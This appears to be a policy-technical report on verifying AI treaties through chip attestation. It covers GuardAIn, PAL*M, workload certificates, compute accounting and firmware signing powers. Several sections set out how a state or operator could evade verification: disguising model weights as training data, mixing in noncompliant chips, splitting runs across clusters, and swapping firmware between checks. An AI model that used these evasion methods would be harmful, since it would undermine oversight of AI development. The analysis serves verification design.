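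Even with encryption and memory locks, the host can still change the job itself. AI software divides a job into tasks, such as copying an input or multiplying two matrices, and queues them on the accelerator. Each task points to an operator binary, the small program that carries it out. A malicious host could add a task that copies secret weights into the output, or point an existing task to a different program.

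GuardAIn detects such changes with message authentication codes (MACs), which are short codes that only someone with the right key can compute. For a job with three operator binaries B₁, B₂ and B₃, the model provider computes a code for each binary and then one for the whole sequence:

b_i = MAC(K_M, B_i)

S = MAC(K_M, b₁ ‖ b₂ ‖ b₃)

It sends S to the data provider. The host decides where in the NPU's memory the binaries will go and sends the list of starting addresses, A, to the data provider, which returns two more codes:

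P₁ = MAC(K_D, A)

P₂ = MAC(K_D, S)

After locking the memory, the NPU reads the starting addresses from the actual task queue and recomputes P₁. If the host has added, removed or redirected a task, the result differs and the NPU aborts the job. The NPU then decrypts the binaries, checks the code for each, and recomputes S and P₂ to confirm that the sequence is the one the model provider prepared. It decrypts the model's weights only after these checks pass.

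In training, a forward pass computes the model's outputs, a backward pass calculates how each weight should change, and an update pass changes the weights. The model provider compiles all three into a single graph in advance, and GuardAIn checks the tasks in all three passes.

Dhar and colleagues compare their design, GuardAIn, with 13 earlier systems for confidential computing on accelerators. By their account, one of the earlier systems, a GPU design called Graviton, attests single tasks, and only GuardAIn attests a whole sequence of tasks.

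### What the prototype cost to run

The prototype needed about 2,000 lines of code and no new hardware. The researchers changed the 910A's firmware, its driver and the software that prepares AI jobs, but ordinary PyTorch programs still worked. A firmware update can therefore give an existing accelerator a substantial new form of attestation. However, the researchers had help from Huawei colleagues who knew the chip's closed firmware, and an outside group could not have installed the changes without the manufacturer's signature.

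They tested language models with up to 13 billion parameters, and trained two image classifiers and a small language model.

| Test on one Ascend 910A | Added time |
|---|---|
| Running GPT-Neo-125M with a 50-token input | 16.03% |
| Running GPT-Neo-125M with a 2,000-token input | 0.91% |
| Running Llama 2, Llama 3 and CodeLlama models with 7–13 billion parameters | Generally under 0.1% |
| Training nanoGPT, with 162 million parameters | 0.16% |
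| Training the ResNet-152 image classifier | About 0.0003% |

The percentage falls for larger models and longer inputs because the computation grows faster than the encryption work. Model loading slows by a larger percentage. For GPT-Neo, the added steps lengthened it by 50–71%, but that was only about 0.17 seconds, and a service normally loads its model once and then answers many requests.

The researchers tested GuardAIn on only one chip, so these figures are not comparable with the training slowdowns that Asad and Grunseid measured on eight NVIDIA GPUs, which came from encrypting traffic between chips. The 910A's general-purpose cores encrypted data at 6.1 GB/s at best and about 1.6 GB/s for larger blocks, while the links between 910A chips carry up to 60 GB/s. Dhar and colleagues conclude that splitting a model across several chips would require dedicated encryption hardware. A training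 run large enough to concern a treaty would use thousands of chips, so the overhead measured on one chip is a poor guide to the overhead of such a run.

### How close does this come to a workload claim?

Unlike a firmware report, GuardAIn's checks depend on the job. They connect a particular sequence of programs, and weights that the model provider has authenticated, to a particular execution on a genuine chip. An update pass in the sequence would also help distinguish training from ordinary use of a finished model.

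GuardAIn produces no signed record of the job, so an inspecting state could not yet use the result as evidence. Its checks determine whether the job runs, and they use keys that the NPU shares with the providers. Anyone who holds K_D could compute P₁ and P₂, so a third party could not accept these codes as proof. To create a workload certificate, the firmware would also have to sign a statement about the tasks with a key that only the chip holds.

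The data provider also has to take S on trust, because without K_M it cannot compute S from a program that both sides have examined. In a treaty test, the inspected state could agree to one program and supply the code for another, and every check would succeed. The states could fix this by using an ordinary hash of the agreed program, which either side could calculate.

The codes omit some parts of the job. Each task specifies where its inputs and working memory are, but P₁ covers only the starting addresses of the programs. The same programs in the same order can perform a different calculation if they read different data. The codes also do not show where the training data came from or how many times the sequence ran, so they cannot establish how much computation went into a model.

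Even a complete record of one job would not account for the chip's other jobs or for other chips. A state could run its declared training with every check in place and use the same accelerators for something else at other times. GuardAIn checks a job because its participants asked for protection, which a state hiding a job would not do.

All of these checks run in firmware that Huawei signs. Dhar and colleagues assume that the NPU is trustworthy and exclude side-channel attacks. Both choices are reasonable for a study of cloud security, but not for a treaty.

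### Ascend and NVIDIA compared

| | Huawei Ascend | NVIDIA GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Public documentation | General description without model names; names of attestation functions for the Atlas 350 | Step-by-step verification, with open-source host drivers and verifier; firmware closed |
| Outside testing | Huawei reports a security certification for some firmware | Independent experiments on the H100 and B300, and a security firm's evaluation |
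| Reference values | Source not identified in the white paper | Signed files from NVIDIA's online service |
| Certificate authority | Not identified for Ascend | NVIDIA |

The certification is under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which a laboratory evaluates a product against stated security requirements. In its white paper, Huawei lists boot firmware, HSM firmware and server-management software as having passed at "EAL4/5+", but does not identify the certificates or the chip models. Readers therefore cannot tell from this claim whether anyone evaluated the attestation of an Ascend accelerator.

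GuardAIn went through academic peer review, which checks the design and reported results but does not independently test the chip. The reviewers noted that the work might be hard to reproduce because the code would not be public. Outsiders could in principle study an Ascend card's traffic, as Gu and colleagues did with the H100.

Reference values are a more basic problem, because without them an inspector could not interpret even a valid Ascend report. NVIDIA publishes these values even for its network devices, in files signed under its own three-level certificate chain. Alibaba Cloud's *构建异构机密计算环境* ("Building a Heterogeneous Confidential Computing Environment") shows customers in China how to check an NVIDIA GPU from a confidential virtual machine on an Intel CPU.

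There are only partial clues about the certificate authority for Ascend chips. Huawei Cloud has a separate authority in each deployment to certify its CPU-based enclaves, but the company does not say that these authorities also certify Ascend chips. Dhar and colleagues assume that the cloud provider has a public key infrastructure through which the model and data providers can authenticate the NPU. This assumption fits awkwardly with the rest of their design, which treats the cloud provider as an attacker. If the cloud provider could certify a false key, it could pose as an NPU and receive the secrets itself.

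Huawei would most likely certify any device identity key on an Ascend chip, since it controls manufacturing. If so, an American inspector would depend on a Chinese company's certificates. Someone with an Atlas 350 could test part of this by calling the two attestation functions, tracing the certificate to its root, and checking whether the evidence contains a fresh nonce and changes when the firmware does.

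## How far is a firmware report from a claim about a workload?

Suppose two servers in one data center each have eight Blackwell GPUs and the same firmware and settings. The first is running a safety evaluation that a treaty permits, scoring an existing model on an agreed set of questions. The second is training a new model that the treaty prohibits. An inspecting state sends a nonce to all sixteen GPUs and gets sixteen valid reports. The device identities and signatures differ, as they would for any two GPUs, but the firmware measurements are identical and match NVIDIA's reference values. The inspecting state cannot tell from the reports that the servers are doing different work.

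To tell the jobs apart, inspectors would need evidence about the host's software, the code the host sent to the GPUs, and the model and data that the code used. If the treaty limited the size of training runs, they would also need the total amount of computation and some assurance that the operator had not withheld records. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three tasks. Compute accounting measures how much a chip has computed, workload classification sorts jobs into types such as training and deployment, and detailed workload verification checks properties of the model or its data. These tasks have different technical requirements, so a chip that could do one might be unable to do the others.

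### The host's software and the code it sends

A GPU runs what the CPU tells it to, so much of the missing evidence is on the host. A confidential virtual machine can supply some of it. On servers with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the operator chooses the virtual machine image, but the CPU's protected software measures the image as the machine is created and later includes the measurement in a signed report. An inspector with a copy of the image then knows which operating system and programs the machine started with.

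That may not be enough to separate the two jobs. If both servers start the same general-purpose image, with Linux, NVIDIA's driver and the PyTorch library, the measurements match again, because the operator loads the evaluation or training script afterwards. An image that contained only the evaluation program and could not load other code would separate them. But AI researchers change their code constantly, and both states would have to examine a new image after each change.

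The image could instead contain software that records whatever it loads later. Petrie and Aarne describe work on this at the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. Keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software present at the start, and a session key signs any code or data that arrives afterwards. An auditor with the complete logs can check that a particular environment ran particular software. However, nothing forces the operator to use an image that keeps logs, so the operator of the two servers could log the evaluation faithfully and start the training run from an ordinary image.

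A record of the GPU programs would be closer to the computation than a record of scripts on the host. Huawei's GuardAIn prototype already checks a sequence of such programs on an Ascend chip. To interpret the record, an inspector has to trust that the accelerator executes each instruction as documented, and that trust is hard to justify if the chip's designer may be helping the inspected state. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running a random sample of the programs on hardware that both sides trust and comparing the results.

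### PAL\*M: evidence about the model and data

In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that ties a job's result to the model and data behind it. It runs the job in a TDX confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 and produces a "property attestation", a signed statement that a specific operation turned specific inputs into specific outputs.

For an evaluation, the virtual machine hashes the model, the test questions, the score and the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers for the model. For training, it hashes the model's architecture, the training data, the settings, the tokenizer and the finished model. It then attaches these hashes, the name of the operation and the verifier's challenge to the CPU's report. The evidence also includes the GPU's attestation, which shows that the job had a genuine GPU in confidential mode. If both imaginary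 servers used PAL\*M, their evidence would differ, because one report would name an evaluation and the other a training operation with a new model as its output.

Large training datasets complicate the hashing. Some exceed 800 GB, too much for the virtual machine's protected memory, so they stay on a disk that the operator controls. If PAL\*M hashed the dataset once at the start, the operator could swap records afterwards. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment the program reads it. But training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for every order. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, which multiplies the individual hashes together. For one pass through n records, it is:

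MSH = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n)

Here dᵢ is the i-th record, and the multiplication takes place in a finite field based on a 2,048-bit prime. The order of multiplication does not affect the result, so two passes in different orders give the same hash. Joining each record to its position in the dataset prevents the operator's disk from supplying record 7 when the program requests record 12.

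The researchers compared each job with the same job run in a confidential virtual machine without PAL\*M. The table shows results for data read from disk, where the overhead is highest.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Evaluating Llama-3.1-8B on a general-knowledge test | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
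| Answering one prompt with Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Answering 50 prompts in a session with Llama-3.1-8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |
| Computing a statistic over the training data | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations. They calculate it as a share of the total time, which gives lower percentages than the table, but two of their Llama results still slightly exceed 11%. The overhead varies because hashing a record takes about 2.5 milliseconds whatever the program does with it, which is little compared with a training step but a lot compared with counting words. Hashing the Llama model and the other inputs takes about 27 seconds whether there is one prompt or 50. When the training data fits in protected memory, the overhead of attesting to the GPT-2 run falls to about 0.01%.

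The low overhead of attested training is encouraging, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and the run used only one GPU. The researchers leave distributed training to future work. Several machines could each hash part of a dataset and combine the hashes, but a verifier would also have to deal with machines that sent false hashes.

An inspector also cannot learn what a file contains from its hash. Given the hash of a training dataset, the inspector can check whether it matches a dataset that both states approved earlier, but cannot tell whether an unfamiliar dataset contains prohibited biological sequences. PAL\*M offers a partial remedy because it can attest to several operations on the same data. The inspected state could run an agreed search program on the dataset, and the inspector could check that the hash in the search result matches the one in the training record, although the reliability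 of the result would depend on the search program.

The researchers used Tamarin, a program for analyzing security protocols, to prove that an attacker who controls the host's software cannot forge PAL\*M's evidence. They assumed that the CPU and GPU hardware are trustworthy and excluded physical attacks such as tapping the memory connection or swapping GPUs. Like any logging software, PAL\*M covers only the jobs that an operator chooses to run with it.

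Commercial products are further behind. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no vendor directly sells certificates that tie each model output to its input, the model's weights and the protected environment the model ran in. The closest products, from Anthropic and Google, sign parts of a model's intermediate reasoning.

### Counting operations on the chip

A treaty might also limit the total computation behind a model. The European Union's AI Act already sets extra obligations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it relies on self-reported figures. A chip could in principle provide the figure instead. O'Gara and colleagues describe a meter inside the chip that counts clock cycles or some other sign of activity, and a security module that signs the readings with a key unique to the device.

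The H100 already has performance counters that track arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic over NVLink and PCIe, according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. However, engineers designed these counters for debugging, and software can access them through firmware interfaces. Ansari considers them the cheapest route to metering but the weakest against an operator who wants to cheat, and suggests them for domestic regulation of cooperative companies. He says tamper-resistant metering needs research and development, and cites one estimate that this would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years, followed by another four years before enough of the chips are in use.

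The H100 turns off its performance counters in confidential mode, so an operator can have PAL\*M's protected evidence about the model and data, or working counters, but not both. NVIDIA might be able to resolve this with firmware that reads the counters privately and signs only a total.

Even an accurate count of operations would not identify the workload. The same 10²⁴ operations could come from training one model or from answering millions of prompts. Training programs also repeat some calculations because that can be faster than retrieving stored results, so the hardware performs more operations than the model requires. An operator could therefore declare an inefficient program, run an efficient one, and use the spare operations for other work.

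### Workload certificates, step by step

Baker and colleagues outline a protocol for combining this evidence. They assume that the accelerators and CPUs have tamper-evident secure boot, so that the firmware and operating system running on them are always trusted. Confidential computing is optional.

1. **Declaration.** When the operator loads a job, it states in a fixed format whether the job is training or inference, which is the use of a finished model. It also identifies the memory locations or data packets that hold the model's weights, the training data and the users' data. The operator does not declare the code separately because the system software can see it.
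2. **Checks on accuracy.** The system software compares the declaration with the code and with the data moving through the cluster. In a training run, for example, the chips should repeatedly combine their results for the declared weights, and those weights should be the cluster's main output at the end.
3. **Checks on compliance.** The software tests whether the model, data and code have the properties that the treaty requires, such as an acceptable score on a safety evaluation.
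4. **Checks on completeness.** The inspecting state confirms that it has a certificate for every large job.

If the operator in the opening example declared that the second server was running an evaluation, the second step should expose the lie, because the weights would keep changing.

There are three ways to carry out the second and third steps. The system software could run the checks on the cluster and sign the result, which is simple but lets the inspected state study the tests in advance. The inspecting state could run secret tests under confidential computing. Or the system software could sign a log of the job, and inspectors could test the log later on a computer that both states have secured. This would let inspectors apply new tests to old jobs, so a state could not be sure that a trick that works today would stay hidden. But the operator would have to store sensitive data, including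 users' prompts, until the inspectors had finished.

### Disguised weights and data

The second step contains the hardest unsolved problem, and stronger cryptography would not help with it. A certificate can prove that a file with a certain hash went into a job, but not that the file matches its label.

The system software cannot safely treat everything that enters a training cluster as training data and everything that leaves it as a model. A program could generate its real training data inside the cluster, or hide a prohibited model's weights in output that looks like ordinary text. A state that secretly trained a prohibited model could also create a clean history for it by encoding the finished weights in a file labeled as training data, then running a "training" program that copies them out. The certificate would accurately record the program, the data file and the final model, and every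 signature would be valid.

Baker and colleagues suggest countering this trick by restricting the structure of the code. Ordinary training repeats the following calculation:

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Here Wᵢ is the set of weights at step i. The gradient gᵢ indicates how small changes in the weights would affect the model's error on the current batch of data, and u is a rule that turns the gradients so far into an update. The protocol would require the operator to submit these parts as separate functions. The rule u would have to be too short to hide a model, perhaps under 10,000 characters of Python. Inspectors could replace the operator's gradient function with their own and check that the results agreed. A program that simply overwrote the weights would not fit this structure.

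The part that runs the model and calculates its error would remain mostly unrestricted, because researchers need freedom to design new models. Inspectors could then concentrate on that part, perhaps using an AI system to read the code. That part might still contain, for example, a function that switches to a safer model when it detects a question from a safety test.

Inspectors could check whether words and symbols appear in the data about as often as they should for its declared type, or measure how well an existing model predicts the data. They could also ask the operator to show where a random sample came from. But a sophisticated state might plant a hidden message in a public dataset years in advance, and AI-generated data has no outside origin to trace. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed recognizing disguised models and data among the main open research problems for on-chip verification.

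The suggested heuristics make cheating more complicated, which has some value because a state would have to disguise the work of thousands of chips for months without making a revealing mistake. But nobody has shown that they would defeat a capable team that had time to study them.

### Chips that keep no records

A cluster could also combine chips that follow the protocol with chips that don't. The noncompliant chips could exchange data with the compliant ones without logging it, and a malicious CPU could send unlogged instructions to a compliant accelerator. Each certificate from the compliant chips might then accurately describe the work they recorded but omit most of the computation.

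Baker and colleagues propose that each chip require its neighbors to present a certificate, signed by the inspecting state, proving that they run the required software. Alternatively, the CPU in charge of a cluster could list the identity of every chip in the workload certificate, so that added or missing chips would be visible. The chips would then have to keep those connections secure, for instance by encrypting all traffic between them. Otherwise an operator could rewire the cluster after passing the identity check.

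A few compromised chips might be enough to defeat these measures. O'Gara and colleagues describe how an operator could split one training run among several clusters that appear to be separate. Each cluster trains on its own share of the data and needs to exchange only averaged gradients with the others, so a small number of compromised chips could pass the gradients between clusters. An inspector would see several training runs of permitted size instead of one large run.

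### Did the operator hand over every certificate?

An operator might create an accurate certificate for a prohibited job and then delete it. To detect this, each chip could count its certificates in storage whose value can only increase, such as fuses that it burns one by one. If the signed count is 412 and the inspectors have 409 certificates, three are missing.

The count does not help if the operator stopped the logging software before the job began. Baker and colleagues therefore look for ways to show that the software ran continuously. The hardware could have a second counter that advances on every clock cycle when approved firmware is not running. Or inspectors could give each chip a password at start-up, held in memory that is erased when the power goes off. A chip that could still return the password months later would not have restarted. The password method would be awkward for a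 data center because accelerators need repairs and updates. All these methods also depend on whoever signs the logging firmware.

Under another method, offline licensing, the chip would send its certificates to the inspecting state at regular intervals and lose some of its functions if no confirmation arrived. This would give the operator a strong reason to submit certificates, but it would also give a rival state the power to slow down the chips.

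### A worked example of compute accounting

Compute accounting approaches completeness from the other direction. Inspectors first estimate how much work the chips could have done, then subtract the work that the certificates cover. Suppose a state declares a cluster of 10,000 accelerators and keeps them running for 30 days:

10,000 chips × 30 days × 24 hours = 7.2 million chip-hours

If the certificates cover 6.5 million chip-hours, 0.7 million are unexplained. That is equivalent to about 970 chips working all month. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, the gap could contain:

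700,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10²⁴ operations

This is a tenth of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A state that hid the same share of its work every month could reach the threshold in ten months, and one with 100,000 chips could do so in one. The gap may also have an innocent cause, since chips fail, wait for data or sit idle between jobs, and a state might easily lose a tenth of its capacity this way. Inspectors would have to ask for an explanation and decide whether to believe it.

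The example assumes that the certificates record chip-hours accurately. If they record only the number of operations, inspectors have to convert operations into hours, and the result depends heavily on the chips' speed. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 6.5 million chip-hours correspond to 9.36 × 10²⁴ operations. If the operator has improved its software and secretly reaches 5 × 10¹⁴, a 25% increase, the declared work takes only 5.2 million chip-hours. That leaves 2 million chip-hours for other work, or 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than three times what the state could hide at the original speed.

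Baker and colleagues would guard against this by assuming that the operator is about as efficient as possible. But if inspectors assume 5 × 10¹⁴ and an honest operator reaches only 4 × 10¹⁴, the same 2 million chip-hours appear to be missing even though the operator has hidden nothing beyond the original gap. The inspecting state could offer technical help so that the operator reaches the assumed speed, but rivals may not want to make each other's clusters more efficient.

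Several of the numbers in the calculation have to come from outside the chip:

| Input | What a chip could sign | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | Its own identity | That no other chips exist |
| 30 days of operation | Clock cycles while the logging firmware runs | What it did while that firmware was absent |
| Speed per chip | Readings from its counters | That the maker's specifications are true and the counted work was useful |
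| 6.5 million certified chip-hours | Its own certificates | That the declared work is genuine and appears only once |

Inspectors could check operating hours with electricity meters on the servers. They could compare a sample of chips with known ones to test the maker's claims about speed. They could search for near-duplicates to find work an operator had declared twice, and re-run random portions of jobs on a trusted cluster to find work it had never carried out.

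Other researchers are trying to obtain evidence about workloads without trusting the accelerator. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the electric current a GPU draws, and cites recordings from H200 GPUs in which training is hidden inside declared model serving. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that enters or leaves a cluster, to provide evidence about both declared and undeclared uses. Such measurements could expose a chip that signs false records, but only in clusters that inspectors know about.

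### Rules that need less evidence

A complete workload claim is necessary only for broad rules, such as a ban on deploying any model that has not passed a safety evaluation. Negotiators could make verification easier by choosing narrower rules.

One option is to let chips run only models on an approved list. Inspectors would then need to know which model each chip was running, but not how a state had trained it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) prefers a list of permitted models to a list of banned ones because it is hard to rule out dangerous abilities in an unfamiliar model. But he notes that today's proprietary hardware and software make it difficult for chips to attest to a model's identity. Disguised weights would also remain a problem, since a program could load a second model as ordinary data.

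If a rule restricted only training, inspectors could ignore most details of how a state used its finished models. They would need to know how much of its computing power went to training and then examine that part closely. Ansari reports that automatic classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against operators who disguise their jobs. Baker and colleagues mention a physical alternative, which is to lock chips into small groups with too little outside bandwidth for large-scale training. They also warn that the line between training and inference is blurring, because developers increasingly use finished models to generate data for training new ones.

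Rules that require a state to do something are easier to check than prohibitions. If a treaty required an agreed evaluation of one named model, a single attestation like PAL\*M's could show that the evaluation took place and what the score was. Inspectors would not need a record of every other job in the data center. They would still have to trust the hardware and the evaluation program, and confirm that the hash in the attestation belonged to the right model.

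Verifying a cap on the computing power a state owns would require no evidence about workloads. Inspectors would count the declared chips, which signed reports from known devices can already help with, and search for undeclared ones by other means.

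## Who can sign, change or revoke the firmware?

An accelerator's firmware produces any record the chip keeps of its work, so the record is only as reliable as the parties that can replace the firmware. Suppose two states examine version 5 of a chip's firmware in March and agree that it logs every job. In April, the chip maker signs version 6, which fixes a real flaw but also skips the log for any job that starts with a secret code. The maker publishes the new hash as a reference value, and the inspected state installs the update. The attestation reports that inspectors collect in May come from genuine chips, carry valid signatures and match the reference values, but they don't show the unlogged jobs.

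They could refuse to accept version 6 until they had examined it, but the chip would run it anyway because it checks only for the maker's signature at boot. IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* treats whoever installs the verification key as the owner of a device's firmware. The vendor is the first owner, since it installs its own key before the sale. By that standard, a company that buys an accelerator may never own its firmware.

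### Six powers over a chip

A chip with secure boot runs only signed firmware, so the power to sign firmware is the most basic one. NVIDIA signs GPU firmware with its own private key, as Gu and colleagues describe. The maker of a chip with Caliptra burns a hash of its public keys into fuses at the factory and then signs the firmware. The four companies on Caliptra's technical committee control the published code, but this does not let them sign firmware for another company's chip. Huawei signs the firmware for the Ascend 910A. Petrie and Aarne point out that several manufacturers make components for each accelerator, so a treaty may have to deal with more than one signer.

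Whoever publishes the reference values defines which firmware counts as normal. If the maker could sign firmware but someone else kept the list of approved hashes, an unapproved version would show up as a mismatch. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two states create the reference values together by emulating a compliant boot under confidential computing, so that the inspected state can keep its code private. The states would then know which hash the agreed firmware produces, but not what that firmware does.

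Whoever certifies device identity keys decides which chips count as genuine. The chip maker does this at first, but the owner of a Caliptra-based chip can later issue its own certificate, and inspectors could then rely on their own register.

Revoking a device certificate makes a verifier reject the chip's reports, but the chip keeps computing. Revoking a signing key has a stronger effect because the chip then rejects firmware signed with that key. The Open Compute Project requires secure boot to include a way to revoke firmware that a vendor has already signed. Caliptra has room for four of the chip maker's ECDSA keys, plus four ML-DSA keys or 32 LMS keys, and burning a fuse retires one of them. All these keys belong to the maker, so replacing a stolen key does not transfer signing authority to anyone else. CHIPS Alliance leaves each maker to decide who may authorize burning the fuses once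 a chip is in use.

To block older versions, Caliptra refuses any firmware whose security version number is lower than a counter stored in fuses. A separate fuse turns this protection off, but inspectors could detect that because one of the chip's certificates covers the setting. On the H100, secure boot cannot show that signed firmware is still approved, so Gu and colleagues look to attestation to detect outdated versions. Blocking old versions protects against known flaws, but it can also hinder inspectors. For example, if the maker raised the minimum to version 6, nobody could return to version 5, even if that was the last version both states had examined.

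Debug access can expose or change what a chip is doing. Under CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, a factory tester programs the token that unlocks debugging during manufacture. A Caliptra chip with debugging on loses its normal identity, and its certificate shows the debug state. Only a cold boot can return the chip to the locked state, and its reports then look normal again.

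| Power | NVIDIA GPUs | Caliptra-based chips | Huawei Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign firmware | NVIDIA | Chip maker, plus the owner if the owner's key is locked in | Huawei, at least for the 910A |
| Publish reference values | NVIDIA | Chip maker; outsiders may be able to compute some | Holder not identified |
| Certify devices | NVIDIA | Chip maker; the owner can add a certificate | Probably Huawei |
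| Revoke certificates | NVIDIA | Chip maker | Unclear for chips; a revocation list exists for software packages |
| Block older firmware | Verifier, using NVIDIA's reference values | Whoever may burn the version fuses | Not established |
| Enable debugging | Host operator can choose a debug mode that fails attestation | Holder of the unlock secrets | Not established |

### How a government could compel the holder

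A government that wanted to misuse these powers could order the company that holds the keys to use them, without breaking any cryptography. In 2016, a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI by supplying signed iPhone software that lacked some of the phone's security limits. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could force a company to sign software. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Apple fought its order publicly, but a company that received a secret order might not be able to warn anyone.

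Governments can also stop a company from using its keys. When the United States restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, it issued a temporary license that let American suppliers keep updating existing Huawei phones and networks. A similar restriction on accelerators, without such a license, could leave a rival's data centers with a flaw that the maker had already fixed elsewhere. A government could also press the maker to revoke the certificates of a rival's chips. The chips would still work, but they would all fail attestation, making the rival appear to be violating the treaty.

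### Can the owner of a Caliptra chip veto the vendor?

Caliptra firmware carries two sets of signatures, one from the vendor (the chip maker) and one from the owner. The owner's signature limits the vendor only if the chip has a fixed record of the owner's key.

If Caliptra has no record of the owner's public key, it takes the key from the firmware package. Anyone can create a key pair, so the vendor could sign a package and add an "owner" signature using a key pair it created. A verifier could notice the unfamiliar key, because Caliptra includes a hash of it in a certificate, but the firmware would still run.

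If the chip holds a hash of the owner's key, Caliptra accepts only firmware signed by both the vendor and the owner. The owner can therefore block a new version by not signing it. But an owner who distrusts the vendor can only keep the old version, because any replacement would also need the vendor's signature.

The owner's veto may also cover less firmware than it seems to. In passive mode, Caliptra checks signatures only on its own firmware and records hashes of the rest, so the vendor could change the firmware that manages the accelerator without the owner's signature. In subsystem mode, Caliptra checks the other firmware against a signed list, using keys that arrive with its own firmware, so the owner's approval covers more of the firmware.

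OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, gives the owner more control. In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the owner signs the bootloader and kernel, and so could in principle replace them.

### Locking and transferring ownership

An owner can burn the hash of its key into fuses, but a later buyer could not remove that hash. Caliptra 2.1 therefore adds a reversible method called device ownership transfer. For this method, CHIPS Alliance follows a specification that NVIDIA engineers wrote and published through the Open Compute Project. CHIPS Alliance announced the feature in October 2025 but also describes the work as still under way.

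The owner has two key pairs. One signs firmware, and the other authorizes changes of ownership. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* explains how the chip stores both public keys in ordinary flash memory, which an attacker might be able to alter. The chip protects this ownership record with a secret key that depends on a count of burned fuses, n:

K_n = KDF(root secret, n)

tag = HMAC(K_n, ownership record)

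KDF is a function that derives one key from another, and the root secret is unique to the chip. The chip has a locked owner only when the count of burned fuses is odd. Locking or unlocking burns one more fuse, which changes K_n. An old ownership record then no longer matches its tag, so nobody can restore an earlier owner by copying back old flash contents. On a locked chip, the start-up code checks the tag at every boot before it loads the owner's key.

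This protects an owner from thieves and previous owners, but not necessarily from the vendor. A special vendor key, which CHIPS Alliance calls the highest privilege in the system, can remove a locked owner from a chip whose ownership record is damaged or missing. The purpose is to rescue chips whose owners have lost their keys, and it does not require the owner's consent. Under a treaty, an operator could erase the record deliberately and have the vendor sign the override. The chip would return to its unclaimed state, in which it accepts the first owner key that anyone installs. (OpenTitan handles this differently, since the chip's creator or current owner must endorse a new owner's keys.)

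Inspectors who checked only the owner's key might miss the change. The operator could override the lock, run other firmware, and then reinstall the old owner's public signing key, which is not secret. The next report would show the old key again. To catch this, a report would also have to show whether the chip was locked and how many fuses it had burned. The specification's list of recommended attestation data includes the keys and the lock status but not the fuse count.

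Vendors can rule out the override, because nobody can ever use it on a chip whose fuse for the vendor's recovery key contains only zeros. The specification also allows, but does not require, vendors to offer owners a way to disable it. An owner's veto is therefore firm only on a chip where the override is disabled or the owner's key is permanently burned into fuses.

Transferring ownership can also weaken protection against old firmware. An owner can set a minimum version, but it resets to the vendor's baseline when ownership changes. A chip might then accept a flawed version that its previous owner had blocked.

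### What runs between checks?

Even if both states controlled every signature, an operator could switch firmware between inspections. It might load an older version with a known flaw, run a prohibited job, and restore the approved version before the next nonce arrived. Baker and colleagues propose several remedies, which work best together.

The states could make secure boot impossible to disable. Hardware often includes an option to turn it off, and a firmware update could remove that option, although attackers have exploited flaws in vendors' earlier attempts to do this. Mandatory secure boot would keep out unsigned firmware, but an older signed version would still run unless the chip blocked it.

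The clock-cycle counter described earlier advances only while the chip runs without properly signed firmware, so it would reveal any such period at the inspectors' next visit. The counter must be large enough not to wrap around to its old value. At 2 billion cycles per second, a 32-bit counter would return to zero every 2.1 seconds, while a 64-bit counter would take about 292 years. If the vendor alone could sign firmware, however, the counter would not advance while a secret version ran. The circuit would therefore have to treat firmware as properly signed only if it carried joint signatures or its hash was on an agreed list.

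Another approach is to send attestation requests at random times and demand fast answers. If an operator ran other firmware 5% of the time, 60 independent checks on one chip would have this chance of catching it at least once:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The answer must arrive before the operator could restore the approved firmware. If a restart takes a minute, a one-hour deadline would be useless. Fast remote checks also need a live connection, and Baker and colleagues warn that such checks may be incompatible with an air gap, which keeps a sensitive facility off outside networks. A device inside the building could send the requests instead, but both states would have to trust it.

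Outside sensors, such as electricity meters, could show whether a chip had been running continuously, because a restart would probably interrupt its normal power use. But Caliptra can replace its own runtime firmware without a restart, and a meter might not detect that. Caliptra's history registers would record such a change, and although a cold boot clears them, the meter would probably detect the cold boot. Using both methods could therefore cover live updates and cold boots for Caliptra's own firmware. The accelerator's other firmware would need a similar history.

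All these remedies depend on the chip measuring its firmware accurately. Baker and colleagues caution that malicious firmware might hide its own properties when it attests to itself, and that inspectors may need to scan the memory that stores the first code the chip runs.

### Options for treaty control

The simplest rule would freeze the firmware. Both states would examine one version, record its hash and accept nothing else. Inspectors would never have to review an update, and the vendor's signing key would matter much less if the chips blocked every other version. But the states could not fix flaws in that version, including any discovered after the treaty took effect. Freezing is more plausible for a very small program, such as one that only measures other firmware and signs the results.

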